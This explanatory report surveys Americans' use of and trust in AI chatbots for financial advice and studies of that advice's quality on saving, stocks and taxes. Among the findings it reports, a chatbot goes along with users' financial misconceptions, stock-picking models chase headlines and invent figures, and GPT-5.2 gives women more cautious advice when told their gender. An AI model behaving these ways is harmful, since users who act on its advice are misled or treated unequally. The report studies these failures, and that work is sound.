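Every survey that breaks its results down by age finds more use among younger people, so Gallup's age pattern is one of its safer findings. The Financial Health Network found that 14% of people aged 18 to 25 use AI for financial advice, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. TD's figures are 77% for Gen Z and 30% for baby boomers. The gap is proportionally smaller in TD's survey, perhaps because older people also use banking apps and get fraud alerts.

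Survey results conflict on whether financially stressed people use AI more. Gallup found use 6 points higher among stressed guidance-seekers than among fulfilled ones. Walster and Waters found no difference between financially healthy and vulnerable households, but higher use among people with upper incomes (9%) than among everyone else (5% to 6%). J.D. Power's March 2026 survey found that financially healthy people were among the most likely to ask AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Financial Advice Sought By Financially Stressed*, although that headline suggests the opposite. Each organization defines financial health differently, but with results this mixed, Gallup's gap is weak evidence that money worries lead people to use chatbots.

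### How fast use is growing

Only surveys that repeat the same question can show growth, and there are few of them. The best is the Financial Health Network's, in which reported use rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. It covered around 7,000 households each year, so sampling error can't explain the 4-point rise. Its latest published figure is from spring 2025, so it can't show what has happened since.

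J.D. Power found 51% in July 2025 and, as Crowdfund Insider reports, 53% in March 2026. If J.D. Power put the question only to AI users, about 2,000 people in each survey, the 2-point change could easily be due to chance. Use in the whole population may still have grown, because the number of AI users was growing. Pew found that the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, although it changed the question slightly. If the share of consumers using AI tools, which J.D. Power put at 51%, grew at the same rate over those eight months, the share of all consumers asking AI about money would have risen from about 26% to about 32%.

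TD's rise from 10% to 55% can't be treated as a trend, because the bank changed pollsters, from Ipsos to Big Village, and the 10% doesn't fit with other answers in the same 2025 survey. Another bank, BMO, had earlier reported that 37% of Americans used AI to help manage their finances, apparently in the poll that Stacker attributes to Ipsos and dates to 2024. If both banks' figures were right, use would have fallen from 37% to 10% and then risen to 55% in about two years. A fivefold rise would also be strange when people's comfort with using AI for particular tasks barely changed between TD's two surveys, moving from 60% to 62% for budgeting and from 59% to 61% for automating savings goals.

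Use more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 3% to 7% in the Financial Health Network's surveys, and has very probably kept rising. Gallup's 13.5% could mean that it has roughly doubled again, but these surveys can't show whether it has. Gallup has no earlier figure for AI, the two organizations asked different questions, and Gallup's list format alone could have lowered its figure by half.

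## How use of AI for money questions relates to confidence in it

Reports on the Gallup survey usually conclude that Americans ask AI about money without trusting it. Kemp calls AI the "clearest divide" between the sources people use and the ones they trust, and Morga describes a "disconnect". Both compare AI use among people who sought financial guidance with confidence in AI among all adults. The comparison looks different when both figures are shares of all adults.

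### Use and confidence among all adults

The table uses the converted shares from the section on percentages. The last column divides use by confidence.

| Source | Used it in the past year | At least some confidence in it | Users per 100 people with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 13.5% | just under 30% | 45 to 50 |
| Family members | 26% | 62% | 42 |
| Friends (for confidence, friends or colleagues) | 17% | 54% | 32 |
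| Financial advisers | 24% | 79% | 30 |

More people have confidence in each of these sources, including AI, than used it. About twice as many adults have at least some confidence in AI as used it for guidance. The ratio for financial advisers is more than three to one.

The usual reading, that Americans use AI for money questions without trusting it, has some support because AI has the most users relative to its confidence rating. But family members come close, and their results aren't reported as a sign that Americans consult relatives they don't trust. Some gap between confidence and use is normal for any source, since people can have confidence in someone's expertise without consulting them, which takes a reason, some time and often a fee.

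The survey's totals don't show how many AI users have confidence in it, but they do limit how many can have "a great deal." Just 3% of adults have that much confidence in AI, so at most 22% of its users can (or 26%, if Gallup rounded down from almost 3.5%). At least 74% of users therefore have some reservations about AI's expertise, or no confidence in it at all.

### Confidence among AI users

The share of AI users who have at least some confidence in AI would settle the matter. Gallup could calculate it from its existing data, because the same people answered both questions, but it hasn't published the figure. Kemp breaks down confidence in AI only by generation. Gallup's full US report finds no link between confidence in AI and financial fulfillment, but doesn't compare confidence with use.

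The generational figures offer a partial substitute. As shares of everyone in each generation, they are:

- Gen Z: 21% used AI and 32% have at least some confidence in it
- millennials: 18% to 20% used it and 36% have confidence
- Gen X: 11% to 13% used it and 27% have confidence
- baby boomers: 5% used it and 15% have confidence

In every generation, more people have confidence in AI than use it for money questions, and the two younger generations are well ahead of the boomers on both measures. This would fit with people who trust AI more being more likely to use it, although being young could also raise confidence and use separately.

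Patterns between groups can also be misleading about individuals. The generations that use AI most use financial advisers least, but individuals don't necessarily choose one or the other. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports a survey in which 63.8% of people with a financial adviser had asked AI about their money in the past 12 months, compared with 38.5% of people without one. The AI advice app Evergreen.ai ran the survey of 1,981 adults aged 25 to 75 who make or share their household's financial decisions. So the generational pattern is fairly weak evidence that people who use AI have confidence in it.

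Other surveys also find that more people trust AI for financial advice than use it. El Issa and Renter report that 45% of adults in NerdWallet's survey would trust a chatbot to give them good personal finance advice, while 26% had ever asked one a money question. The 45% is much higher than Gallup's figure, perhaps because respondents had to choose between yes and no, and perhaps because "good advice" is a lower standard than "expertise".

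People's trust in AI also depends on the task. In TD Bank's 2026 survey, according to American Banker, 62% of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously. So someone could ask a chatbot how a Roth IRA works, believe the answer, and still tell Gallup that they have little confidence in AI's expertise in managing money.

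### Why people might use a source they rate low

Some users surely do have little confidence in AI, even if nobody knows how many. NerdWallet asked 496 people who had used a chatbot for money questions why they did so, and El Issa and Renter give these reasons:

- wanting a quick answer: 50%
- not wanting to search through several websites: 35%
- wanting a response without judgment: 28%
- AI being more affordable than a human expert: 22%
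- embarrassment about asking a real person: 12%
- having no access to a financial adviser or other expert: 12%

More users chose speed as a reason for using AI than chose either cost or lack of access, the explanations that news reports usually give. At most 34% chose either of those. The Evergreen.ai survey is also evidence against cost as the main reason, since people who already had an adviser used AI more heavily. Almazora notes that the AI users in that survey tended to be wealthier. An adviser's client may still prefer to ask a chatbot a small question than to wait for an appointment.

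Embarrassment could lead people to choose AI even when they think a human would give better advice. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino describes research by So, Sussman and Yang in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. But people were less willing to tell a financial adviser about a problem caused by frivolous spending than about one caused by a medical emergency. An adviser who knows only part of a problem can't help much, so for some problems it may be reasonable to choose a less competent source that people will tell everything.

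Financial stress seems less strongly linked to using AI than to using other free sources. Kemp reports that 43% of financially stressed people who sought guidance went to family, compared with 19% of fulfilled people, and 28% went to friends, compared with 13%. For AI, the figures were 21% for stressed people and 15% for fulfilled people. Stressed people were more than twice as likely to ask family or friends, but only 1.4 times as likely to ask AI. They are also younger on average, which could explain much of the difference for all three sources.

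Another possible reason is that people mostly ask AI questions that matter little or whose answers they can check. The evidence is mixed. A third of the users in NerdWallet's survey trusted chatbots more for basic questions than for complex ones, and Verasight's respondents were more likely to have researched a financial topic with AI than to have made a decision based on it. But El Issa and Renter found that 49% of Americans don't feel confident judging whether a chatbot's financial advice is accurate, so many people may be unable to check the answers they get.

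### How people judge a particular piece of advice

Survey questions are about AI in general, but a user has to decide whether to believe a specific answer. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested how people make that judgment. The participants were 285 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read four short stories about someone facing a financial decision and evaluated one piece of advice for each, for a total of 1,140 evaluations.

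The eight stories included ones about travel insurance, a credit card balance, graduate school and a portfolio concentrated in one stock. The researchers chose them to cover every combination of high or low stakes, high or low uncertainty about future events, and high or low verifiability, meaning whether an established financial principle gives a clear answer.

The researchers prepared three versions of the advice for each story. ChatGPT wrote the first in the neutral, impersonal style of an AI assistant, and a researcher checked it. The researchers then rewrote it by hand as a certified planner's advice, which was measured and professional, with principles and trade-offs, and as an online community's advice, which was chatty and drew on personal experience. All three versions had the same facts, numbers, main reasoning and recommendation.

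The researchers varied the source label separately from the style to distinguish the effect of an expert label from that of expert-sounding advice. One group of participants saw the correct label on each piece of advice, another saw no label, and a third saw a wrong label, such as an AI label on a planner-style answer.

The planner style scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the AI style on a combined rating of readability, reasoning and fit with the person's situation. It also scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on concern that the advice could mislead someone or cause financial harm. The online community style also did better than the AI style on these ratings, by 0.22 and 0.13 standard deviations respectively, although people thought its source was less knowledgeable.

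Labels mattered less, though an expert label raised the rating of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label. An AI label made no statistically significant difference to any of the four initial ratings: the combined rating, safety concern, the source's knowledge, and whether the advice acknowledged risks. If Americans' low general confidence in AI carried over to particular answers, the AI label should have lowered the scores. With only about 95 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

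*Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?* describes a 2024 study in which the foundation of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, showed people the same information labeled as coming from either AI or a financial professional. About a third trusted projections of stock and bond performance whether the label named AI (34%) or a professional (33%), but more people trusted information on homeownership when they thought it came from a professional. Only 5% of respondents used AI for information when making financial decisions, so trust in AI far exceeded use then too.

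Kapadia and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of trust was a participant's rating of the advice's overall quality. With the other ratings held equal, a participant who rated quality one standard deviation higher rated trust about 0.61 higher. Trust was the strongest predictor (0.59) of intended reliance, meaning how comfortable a participant would feel following the advice, and overall quality was second (0.21). The perceived knowledge of the source mattered mostly through the quality rating, which it predicted better than any other rating did (0.49).

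With all these ratings included, the statistical models explained 76% of the variation in trust and 83% in intended reliance. On their own, advice style, source label, type of decision and familiarity with the situation explained only 11% and 15%, respectively. The high percentages are less impressive than they look because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, on the same seven-point scale, and "I would trust this advice" means nearly the same as feeling comfortable following it. The researchers don't claim that one rating caused another.

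The ranking task is easier to interpret. Participants ranked all three versions for a new story. The planner style came first for 47%, the online community style for 29% and the AI style for 24%. The order was the same among people who saw no labels. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking, while 66% named clear reasoning.

These results suggest that people rarely intend to follow an answer they don't trust, whatever they think of AI in general. They also suggest that presentation alone can easily gain people's trust. Anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a financial planner, which will make the same advice seem better and safer.

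Two-thirds of the participants had already used AI for personal finance and 47% used AI frequently, so they weren't typical Americans. They judged advice for a fictional person, with none of their own money involved. The versions were not perfectly equal either. Independent readers found potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the online community's anecdotes.

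### What people do with the answers

If users didn't trust AI, few would probably act on its advice. The share who do varies between surveys. In the table, "AI users" means people who had asked AI about money or used it for their finances, and the last column is a rough calculation from the published figures.

| Survey | Share of AI users who acted | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| El Issa and Renter, US | 27% | 7% |
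| Verasight, US | 35% to 71% | 9% to 18% |
| JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026), Canada | 73% | 19% |
| Evergreen.ai, reported by Almazora, US | 78% | 38% |

Verasight's figure is a range because people could choose more than one answer. In its survey, 9% of adults had relied on AI for a saving or spending decision, 5% for an investment and 4% for choosing a financial company. The share who had relied on AI for at least one of these is between 9%, if the groups overlap completely, and 18%, if they don't overlap at all.

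The Canadian figure comes from a JD Power survey of bank and credit card customers in early 2026. It found that 64% had used AI tools in the past year, and 41% of those had used them for financial advice. Of the people who got financial advice from AI, 73% acted on it. A similar share of customers act on advice from their bank, which suggests that users have some confidence in the AI's answers.

It is unclear why NerdWallet's figure is so much lower. Respondents may have understood "acting" on advice differently in each survey, since it could mean anything from canceling a subscription to selling shares. Evergreen.ai's percentage also covers only the AI users who answered the follow-up question. It is safe to conclude that at least a substantial minority of users, and possibly a large majority, act on what AI tells them.

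Acting on an answer is better evidence of trust when the person didn't check it first. NerdWallet asked people about the most recent time they had followed a chatbot's advice. According to El Issa and Renter, 20% acted right away, 36% asked the chatbot follow-up questions, 29% did more research online, 9% talked to a financial adviser and 5% talked to someone else they trusted. These shares add up to 99%, so there was little or no overlap, and the 56% in the first two groups seem to have acted without consulting anything except the chatbot.

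In the Evergreen.ai survey, 28.7% of AI users had acted on an answer without checking it, or about 37% of those who had acted on one. Among AI users with a financial adviser, 41.9% had done so, compared with 14.4% of those without one. This is surprising because people with an adviser have someone to ask. Almazora reports that the study suggests people used to professional guidance may treat a chatbot as one more adviser, but the study has no evidence on the cause. Evergreen.ai sells a product that competes with ordinary chatbots, so it benefits from the impression that people rely on them too readily.

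NerdWallet also asked people who had acted on AI advice how it turned out. Thirty-nine percent said it improved their finances, 29% said it hurt them and 32% said it made no difference. Only about 134 people answered, so the 29% has a margin of error of roughly ±8 points even if they were a random sample. The 10-point lead of good outcomes over bad ones could be chance. Results are also an imperfect guide to the quality of the advice. A sensible investment can lose money in its first month, and someone who paid off a credit card on a chatbot's advice might well have done it anyway.

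### Whether a chatbot can correct financial misconceptions

People's willingness to believe AI could also do some good if it helped them give up mistaken ideas about money. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments at MIT that tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants rated their agreement, from −100 to 100, with 10 common misconceptions, such as that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable or that zero-commission trades cost nothing. They did not know that these were misconceptions. Each person then explained why they held their strongest misconception, and a chatbot tried to talk them out of it. The researchers had given the chatbot the correct reasoning, collected from finance professors.

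In the first experiment, each of the 239 people in the analysis also discussed a neutral opinion with a chatbot, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. This shows how far people's views shift after any conversation of this kind. Belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement. People mostly ended up near the middle of the scale, unsure about the misconception but not convinced it was false.

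The effect was still there 10 days later, but only 114 people, 41% of those eligible, came back for the follow-up. They resembled the others in age, education, income and financial literacy, but people who found the conversation useful may have been more willing to return. How long the effect lasts beyond 10 days is unknown.

The second experiment's analysis compared 721 people in four groups. Some talked with the persuading chatbot, some discussed their belief with a chatbot told to stay neutral, some wrote down their own reasons, and some did an unrelated task. The persuading chatbot reduced belief by 49 points compared with the unrelated task. The neutral chatbot and the writing exercise made no difference on average.

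The 49-point effect may be somewhat too high. Ross and colleagues excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the group with the persuading chatbot, which removed 41 of its 185 remaining members. People who barely engage are probably harder to persuade. Even if none of those 41 had changed their minds, the effect would still be about 38 points.

The neutral chatbot strengthened some people's belief in the misconception. The share who moved at least 5 points further toward it was 10.8% after the unrelated task, about 20% after writing down their own reasons, and 27.6% after the neutral chatbot. One possible reason is that GPT-4o did not reliably identify the misconceptions as false. When the researchers had it rate the statements several times, its average ratings indicated agreement with several of the false ones, and its ratings of the same statement sometimes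 ranged from agreement to disagreement.

Zaino overgeneralizes in presenting this as a finding about "off-the-shelf" chatbots. The researchers told the neutral chatbot to help people reflect and not to change their minds in any direction. An ordinary AI assistant has no such instruction and may well correct a user who claims that trading is free. Newer models may also recognize these misconceptions more consistently than GPT-4o did. The result is better evidence of the effects of a chatbot going along with a mistake than of how often ordinary assistants do so.

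The third experiment varied how advanced the arguments were. Arguments that matched a person's estimate of their financial knowledge reduced belief in the misconception by 54 points. Arguments well below that level reduced it by only about half as much, and people who got them rated the chatbot as less competent. Arguments above that level worked about as well as matched ones. The size of the difference between matched and simpler arguments is uncertain because exclusions left 44% of the matched group in the analysis, compared with 80% of the group that got simpler arguments.

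All three experiments measured what people said they believed shortly after a chatbot had argued with them, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiments did not measure whether anyone saved or invested differently.

In the first experiment, people who found the chatbot more credible changed their minds more. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable about finance than average tended to find it more credible, and they moved about 23 points further than people who considered themselves more knowledgeable. That helped them here, because the researchers had made sure the chatbot argued for the right answer. The same people would presumably be the easiest to persuade of a wrong answer, though the experiments didn't test that.

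## How sound AI's saving and investing advice is

AI gives mostly sound advice on the broad questions of how much to save and how to invest it. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Financial Advice* (2026), in which Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, economists at MIT and Stanford, simulated what would happen to people who followed an LLM's advice every year from age 22. AI does much worse at picking individual stocks and filling in tax returns.

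### Life cycle theory as a yardstick

Choukhmane and colleagues judged the advice against life cycle theory, the economic account of how a household should save, spend and invest over a lifetime when its future income and investment returns are uncertain. They didn't judge it by outcomes, because investors can get lucky with bad advice.

The theory starts from the idea that people are better off with a fairly steady standard of living than with plenty in some years and hardship in others. A household should therefore save while its earnings are high, keep a buffer for bad years and spend its savings in retirement. It should hold some shares, which earn more than bonds on average, but spread them across the whole market, because betting on one company adds risk without raising the average return.

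The equity share, the part of a person's savings in company shares or share funds, should usually fall later in life. A 30-year-old has decades of wages ahead, which for most people are steadier than share prices, while a 64-year-old has little time left to earn back losses from a crash.

### How the simulation worked

The researchers recruited 1,000 US adults through Prolific and asked each to write three prompts to an AI assistant. The first described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed Prolific's check for AI-written responses and 15 whose prompts didn't address the topics, which left 952. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third gave a dollar amount.

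The simulation then followed 1,000 imaginary people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their pay goes up and down, they sometimes lose their jobs, and their investments rise and fall at random in a pattern fitted to US history. Each year, for each person, it went through these steps:

1. It drew the prompts of a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the imaginary person's own.
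2. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned that answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment: cash and bonds, diversified share funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
4. It drew the year's pay, employment and investment returns, and updated the person's savings.

One of the imaginary people was 26, took home $62,223 a year and had $24,380 in savings. The prompts came from a 25-year-old who wanted to "go out more and enjoy my life without sacrificing my savings". GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, automatic investing of perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $12,445 for share funds.

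The main strength of this method is that ordinary people wrote the questions. Other tests of AI's financial advice have mostly used investor profiles that researchers made up, which tend to be clearer and more complete than what people type.

### Where the advice does well

Following the advice every year would bring most people closer to the theory than they are now.

| | What respondents reported | Following GPT-5.2 every year |
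|---|---|---|
| Savings below $10,000 | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody after age 30 |
| Owning any shares | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average equity share | About 30% | About 65% |
| Equity share by age | Flat, or rising until 55 | Falling after about 45 |

Nearly all the recommended shares were in diversified funds. By retirement, about 35% of the imaginary people owned some individual stocks and about half owned crypto, gold or similar assets, but each category made up only 2% to 3% of its owners' savings.

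GPT-5.2's advice also changed sensibly with what people wrote. When a prompt mentioned inflation or a possible recession, the recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher and the equity share about 2 points lower. Mentioning financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 points, which makes sense for someone who needs the money now.

This comparison makes the AI look too good, though, because the imaginary people follow every piece of advice to the dollar for decades, and hardly anyone does that. The $10,000 test is also easy to pass. Someone who takes home $40,000 and saves a tenth of it reaches $10,000 in the third year, so almost any savings plan would pass the test by age 30 if people stuck to it. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single round of advice to respondents' real finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and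 the average equity share by about 5.

Still, the advice could easily have been bad. Developers don't train general-purpose LLMs to improve household finances, and an assistant that tells people what they want to hear might have encouraged them to buy crypto. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), De Silva says that AI is imperfect but better than what many people rely on now, such as a quick web search or the opinions of friends and relatives. That may be true, but the study compared AI's advice with what people do, not with their friends' advice.

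### Where the advice falls short

GPT-5.2 recommends saving more than the theory can easily explain. In the researchers' life cycle model, people plan their spending to maximize the expected total of

β^t × u(c_t)

over all future years, where c_t is spending in year t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and β is the discount factor, or how much next year's satisfaction counts compared with this year's. Economists normally expect β to be slightly below 1. The value that best reproduced GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034. At that value, satisfaction 30 years from now counts about 2.7 times as much as satisfaction today, and few people feel that way. One explanation that Choukhmane and colleagues suggest is that GPT-5.2 sets high targets because people tend to fall short of them.

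The AI advice is also cautious about spending in retirement. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of a person's savings, in line with the "4% rule" that many financial advisers use, while the life cycle model almost never recommends withdrawing so little. Part of this gap may come from the model, which leaves out good reasons that real retirees often have to withdraw less. It assumes that retirees die by 90, don't care about leaving anything to their children and face no nursing-home bills.

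The advice on saving before retirement also relied on rules of thumb. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the recommended saving rates, and multiples of $5,000 made up 34% of the recommended saving amounts. This suggests that GPT-5.2's advice wasn't closely tailored to each person's circumstances, though the rounding itself does little harm, since saving 10% instead of 11% hardly matters in any one year.

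The advice after a job loss is a more serious problem. When income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 advised people to cut their spending by about the same proportion, even if they had plenty of savings. In the life cycle model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings. Although GPT-5.2 was very good at telling people to build a buffer, mentioning emergency funds or other ready cash in 84% of its answers, it did badly at telling them to use it. Real households also cut back sharply when someone loses a job, so the advice doesn't improve on what people already do.

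GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance, which means buying and selling to return to a chosen mix of investments. If someone has $65,000 in stocks and $35,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 30% while bonds stay level, stocks go from 65% to 71% of the portfolio. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing investments unchanged, so the percentage they held in stocks moved almost one-for-one with the market. Real investors' portfolios drift only about half as much, according to earlier research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. After a long boom, people who never rebalance have more to lose in a crash than they planned.

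The researchers found the same strengths and weaknesses when they repeated the exercise with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. The discount factors were 1.054 and 1.032 respectively, so GPT-5.6 Terra was almost as cautious as GPT-5.2. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort because that is close to what most ChatGPT users get. They don't report whether it gives better advice when it reasons for longer.

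### What a more structured prompt repaired

The researchers also wrote their own prompt. In it, they told GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as a financial adviser with academic training in life cycle planning. They gave the person's age, job, income and account balances, and stated what to assume about investment returns, taxes and Social Security.

With this prompt, GPT-5.2 used fewer round numbers and had retirees spend more of their savings. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The estimated discount factor dropped to 0.99, a normal value. But the prompt didn't fix the lack of rebalancing, and the portfolios drifted just as much as before.

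Fuller financial details explain little of the improvement. In another test, Choukhmane and colleagues kept the respondents' own wording, added all the financial details and asked for dollar amounts directly. The share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 19%, but the cuts after a job loss and the drift barely changed. Most of the improvement must have come from the instructions and assumptions in the researchers' prompt.

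One of those assumptions was that the client was single, had no dependents and didn't care about wealth after death. An adviser would likely tell such a client that they can spend more. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from giving GPT-5.2 the same assumptions as the model the researchers judged it against. A parent who hopes to leave money to their children couldn't honestly use the same prompt. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, presents the result more simply, as better questions getting better answers.

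### Why some people's prompts led to less wealth

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation using one group's prompts at a time. They kept every pay rise, job loss and market return the same, so any difference in wealth came from what people wrote and how GPT-5.2 answered.

| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
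| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Total saving 4.3% lower |

The dollar amounts and percentages don't match exactly because the researchers calculated the percentages from the logarithm of wealth, which gives the richest people less weight. The "lower financial literacy" group includes anyone who got at least one of five quiz questions wrong, which was 598 of the 952 respondents.

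Advice that leads to less wealth isn't necessarily worse. The gaps by gender and literacy come mostly from holding fewer shares. Shares earn more on average but are riskier, so someone who would panic and sell in a crash may be better off with fewer. The gap by AI experience comes from saving less, but GPT-5.2 recommends more saving than the theory does, so by that standard the people with less wealth may have received better advice.

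The gender gap could have two causes: men and women may ask different things, or GPT-5.2 may answer them differently. To separate these, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Then they estimated

change in equity share = a × (a woman wrote the prompt) + b × (the label says woman)

while comparing only people of similar age, income and employment status. The equity share here counts only diversified funds. Because the labels were random, b measures how GPT-5.2 responds to the stated gender alone, and a measures the effect of what women and men wrote.

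The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for a and −0.54 for b, so about two-thirds of the total gap of 1.5 points came from what people wrote in their prompts and one-third from GPT-5.2's response to the label. For example, women wrote more about debt and safe deposits, and men more about stocks and investment strategies. The split is approximate, since sampling error alone puts b anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.83, but the label very likely had some effect.

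Vereckey mistakenly applies the two-thirds figure to the wealth gap. The experiment measured the advice given in a single year, and Choukhmane and colleagues say it doesn't break down the lifetime gap.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 is wrong to treat the gender label as relevant. It may be using gender as a clue to someone's appetite for risk, or it may be repeating a stereotype from its training data. Either way, a woman who mentions her gender gets slightly more cautious advice without being told why. Race labels made almost no difference, but developers may have trained the models specifically not to react to statements like "I am Black", and the experiment didn't test subtler signals such as names or dialect.

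### Stock picks

Most respondents in that study wanted to know how to divide their savings, and GPT-5.2 recommended funds. People who ask an AI for a portfolio of stocks get much riskier advice. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs and tracked how the stocks performed afterward. Collecting the recommendations in advance matters because, when an LLM picks stocks for a past year, its training data may already include which ones went up.

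According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), researchers tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with questions an untrained investor might ask. ChatGPT's portfolio had about 20 holdings, mostly large technology companies, with 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. If Nvidia's share price halved, the portfolio would lose 9% to 10% of its value. The portfolio became even more concentrated as ChatGPT managed it.

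Carlin and colleagues conclude that the LLMs chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The recommended companies had nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. Some of that gap must reflect size, since big companies get more coverage whatever their prospects. Still, a company's fame is a poor reason to buy its shares, because the price usually reflects widely reported news already.

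The portfolios beat the S&P 500. To test whether this was skill, the researchers compared each stock with others of similar size, price relative to book value and recent performance. The returns did not differ from those of similar stocks by a statistically significant amount. The picks had done well largely because that kind of stock was doing well at the time. The report is preliminary, and a short record can't rule out a small amount of skill, but the results give no good reason to take so much risk on a few companies.

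Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) are somewhat more optimistic in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with a simple question, a structured prompt and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The answers contained financial misconceptions, errors carried over from one step to the next, and outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, the LLMs were able to outperform the market. But investors who can spot and correct an invented earnings figure need the AI's help much less than most people do.

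### Tax returns

None of these studies tested whether AI answers tax, debt, insurance or housing questions correctly. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5 Mini counted debt payments as ordinary spending, although "debt" was one of the most common words in people's prompts. It also didn't account for whether savings went into a tax-favored account, so good advice about a Roth IRA wasn't counted.

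Tax is the easiest of these subjects to test, because a tax return has a right answer. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models on 51 sets of taxpayer details. The best model got less than a third of the federal returns right. The models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, used the same collection of cases to test much newer models in October 2026:

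| Model | Returns fully correct | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

Even with web search, the best model got a third of the returns wrong. More lenient scoring raises its result to 78%. The models got far more of the individual lines right, about 83% for GPT-6 without search, but one wrong line can make every line that depends on it wrong too. Some lines on these forms depend on 30 successive calculations.

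The same models did much better when they wrote a computer program to do the calculations. GPT-6 turned the tax forms and their instructions into code, and the researchers had it correct the code until its results matched a set of returns prepared by people. The finished program then got 100% of a separate set of returns right. Even the first draft scored 95%. The percentages suggest that the programs were tested on about 40 returns and the unaided models on about 50, so the comparison may not be exact, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap. GPT-6 can evidently handle the rules well enough to code them, but goes wrong when it has to apply hundreds of them in a row without a program like ordinary tax software.

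Journalists got similar results with chatbots. In March 2026 The New York Times gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok eight fictional tax situations. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that the chatbots miscalculated the refund or the amount owed by more than $2,000 on average. They did better when the reporters sorted every figure by the tax document it belonged to, a large part of the work of doing a tax return. They were good at answering simple tax questions and explaining complicated forms in plain language. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* also found that three chatbots did well on questions with clear-cut answers, though their answers varied when the questions were repeated.

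### Debt, insurance, housing and savings products

Evidence on the remaining subjects is thinner. *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (Hean, Saha and Saha, 2024) tested ten models on 554 quiz questions, and they answered 68% correctly on average. Scores ranged from 80% to 100% on insurance, from 60% to 90% on mortgages and from 40% to 80% on credit cards. Those models are long out of date, and each topic seems to have had only about ten questions, so the differences between topics don't mean much now.

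Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test with harder questions in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They had AI write 199 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on lifetime financial planning. They report that commercial models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well in most areas, including major life decisions, while smaller open models had more trouble with debt, tax and insurance. But the paper also gives an error rate of 50% for the best model, which is hard to reconcile with doing well in most areas. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the test is weak evidence for or against the soundness of AI's financial advice.

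In 2026 the British consumer organization Which? asked five AI tools 15 common questions about debt, tax, insurance, mortgages, pensions and savings. It tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, along with Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity lowest, at 58%. The organization's own experts graded each answer out of 20, so the percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct.

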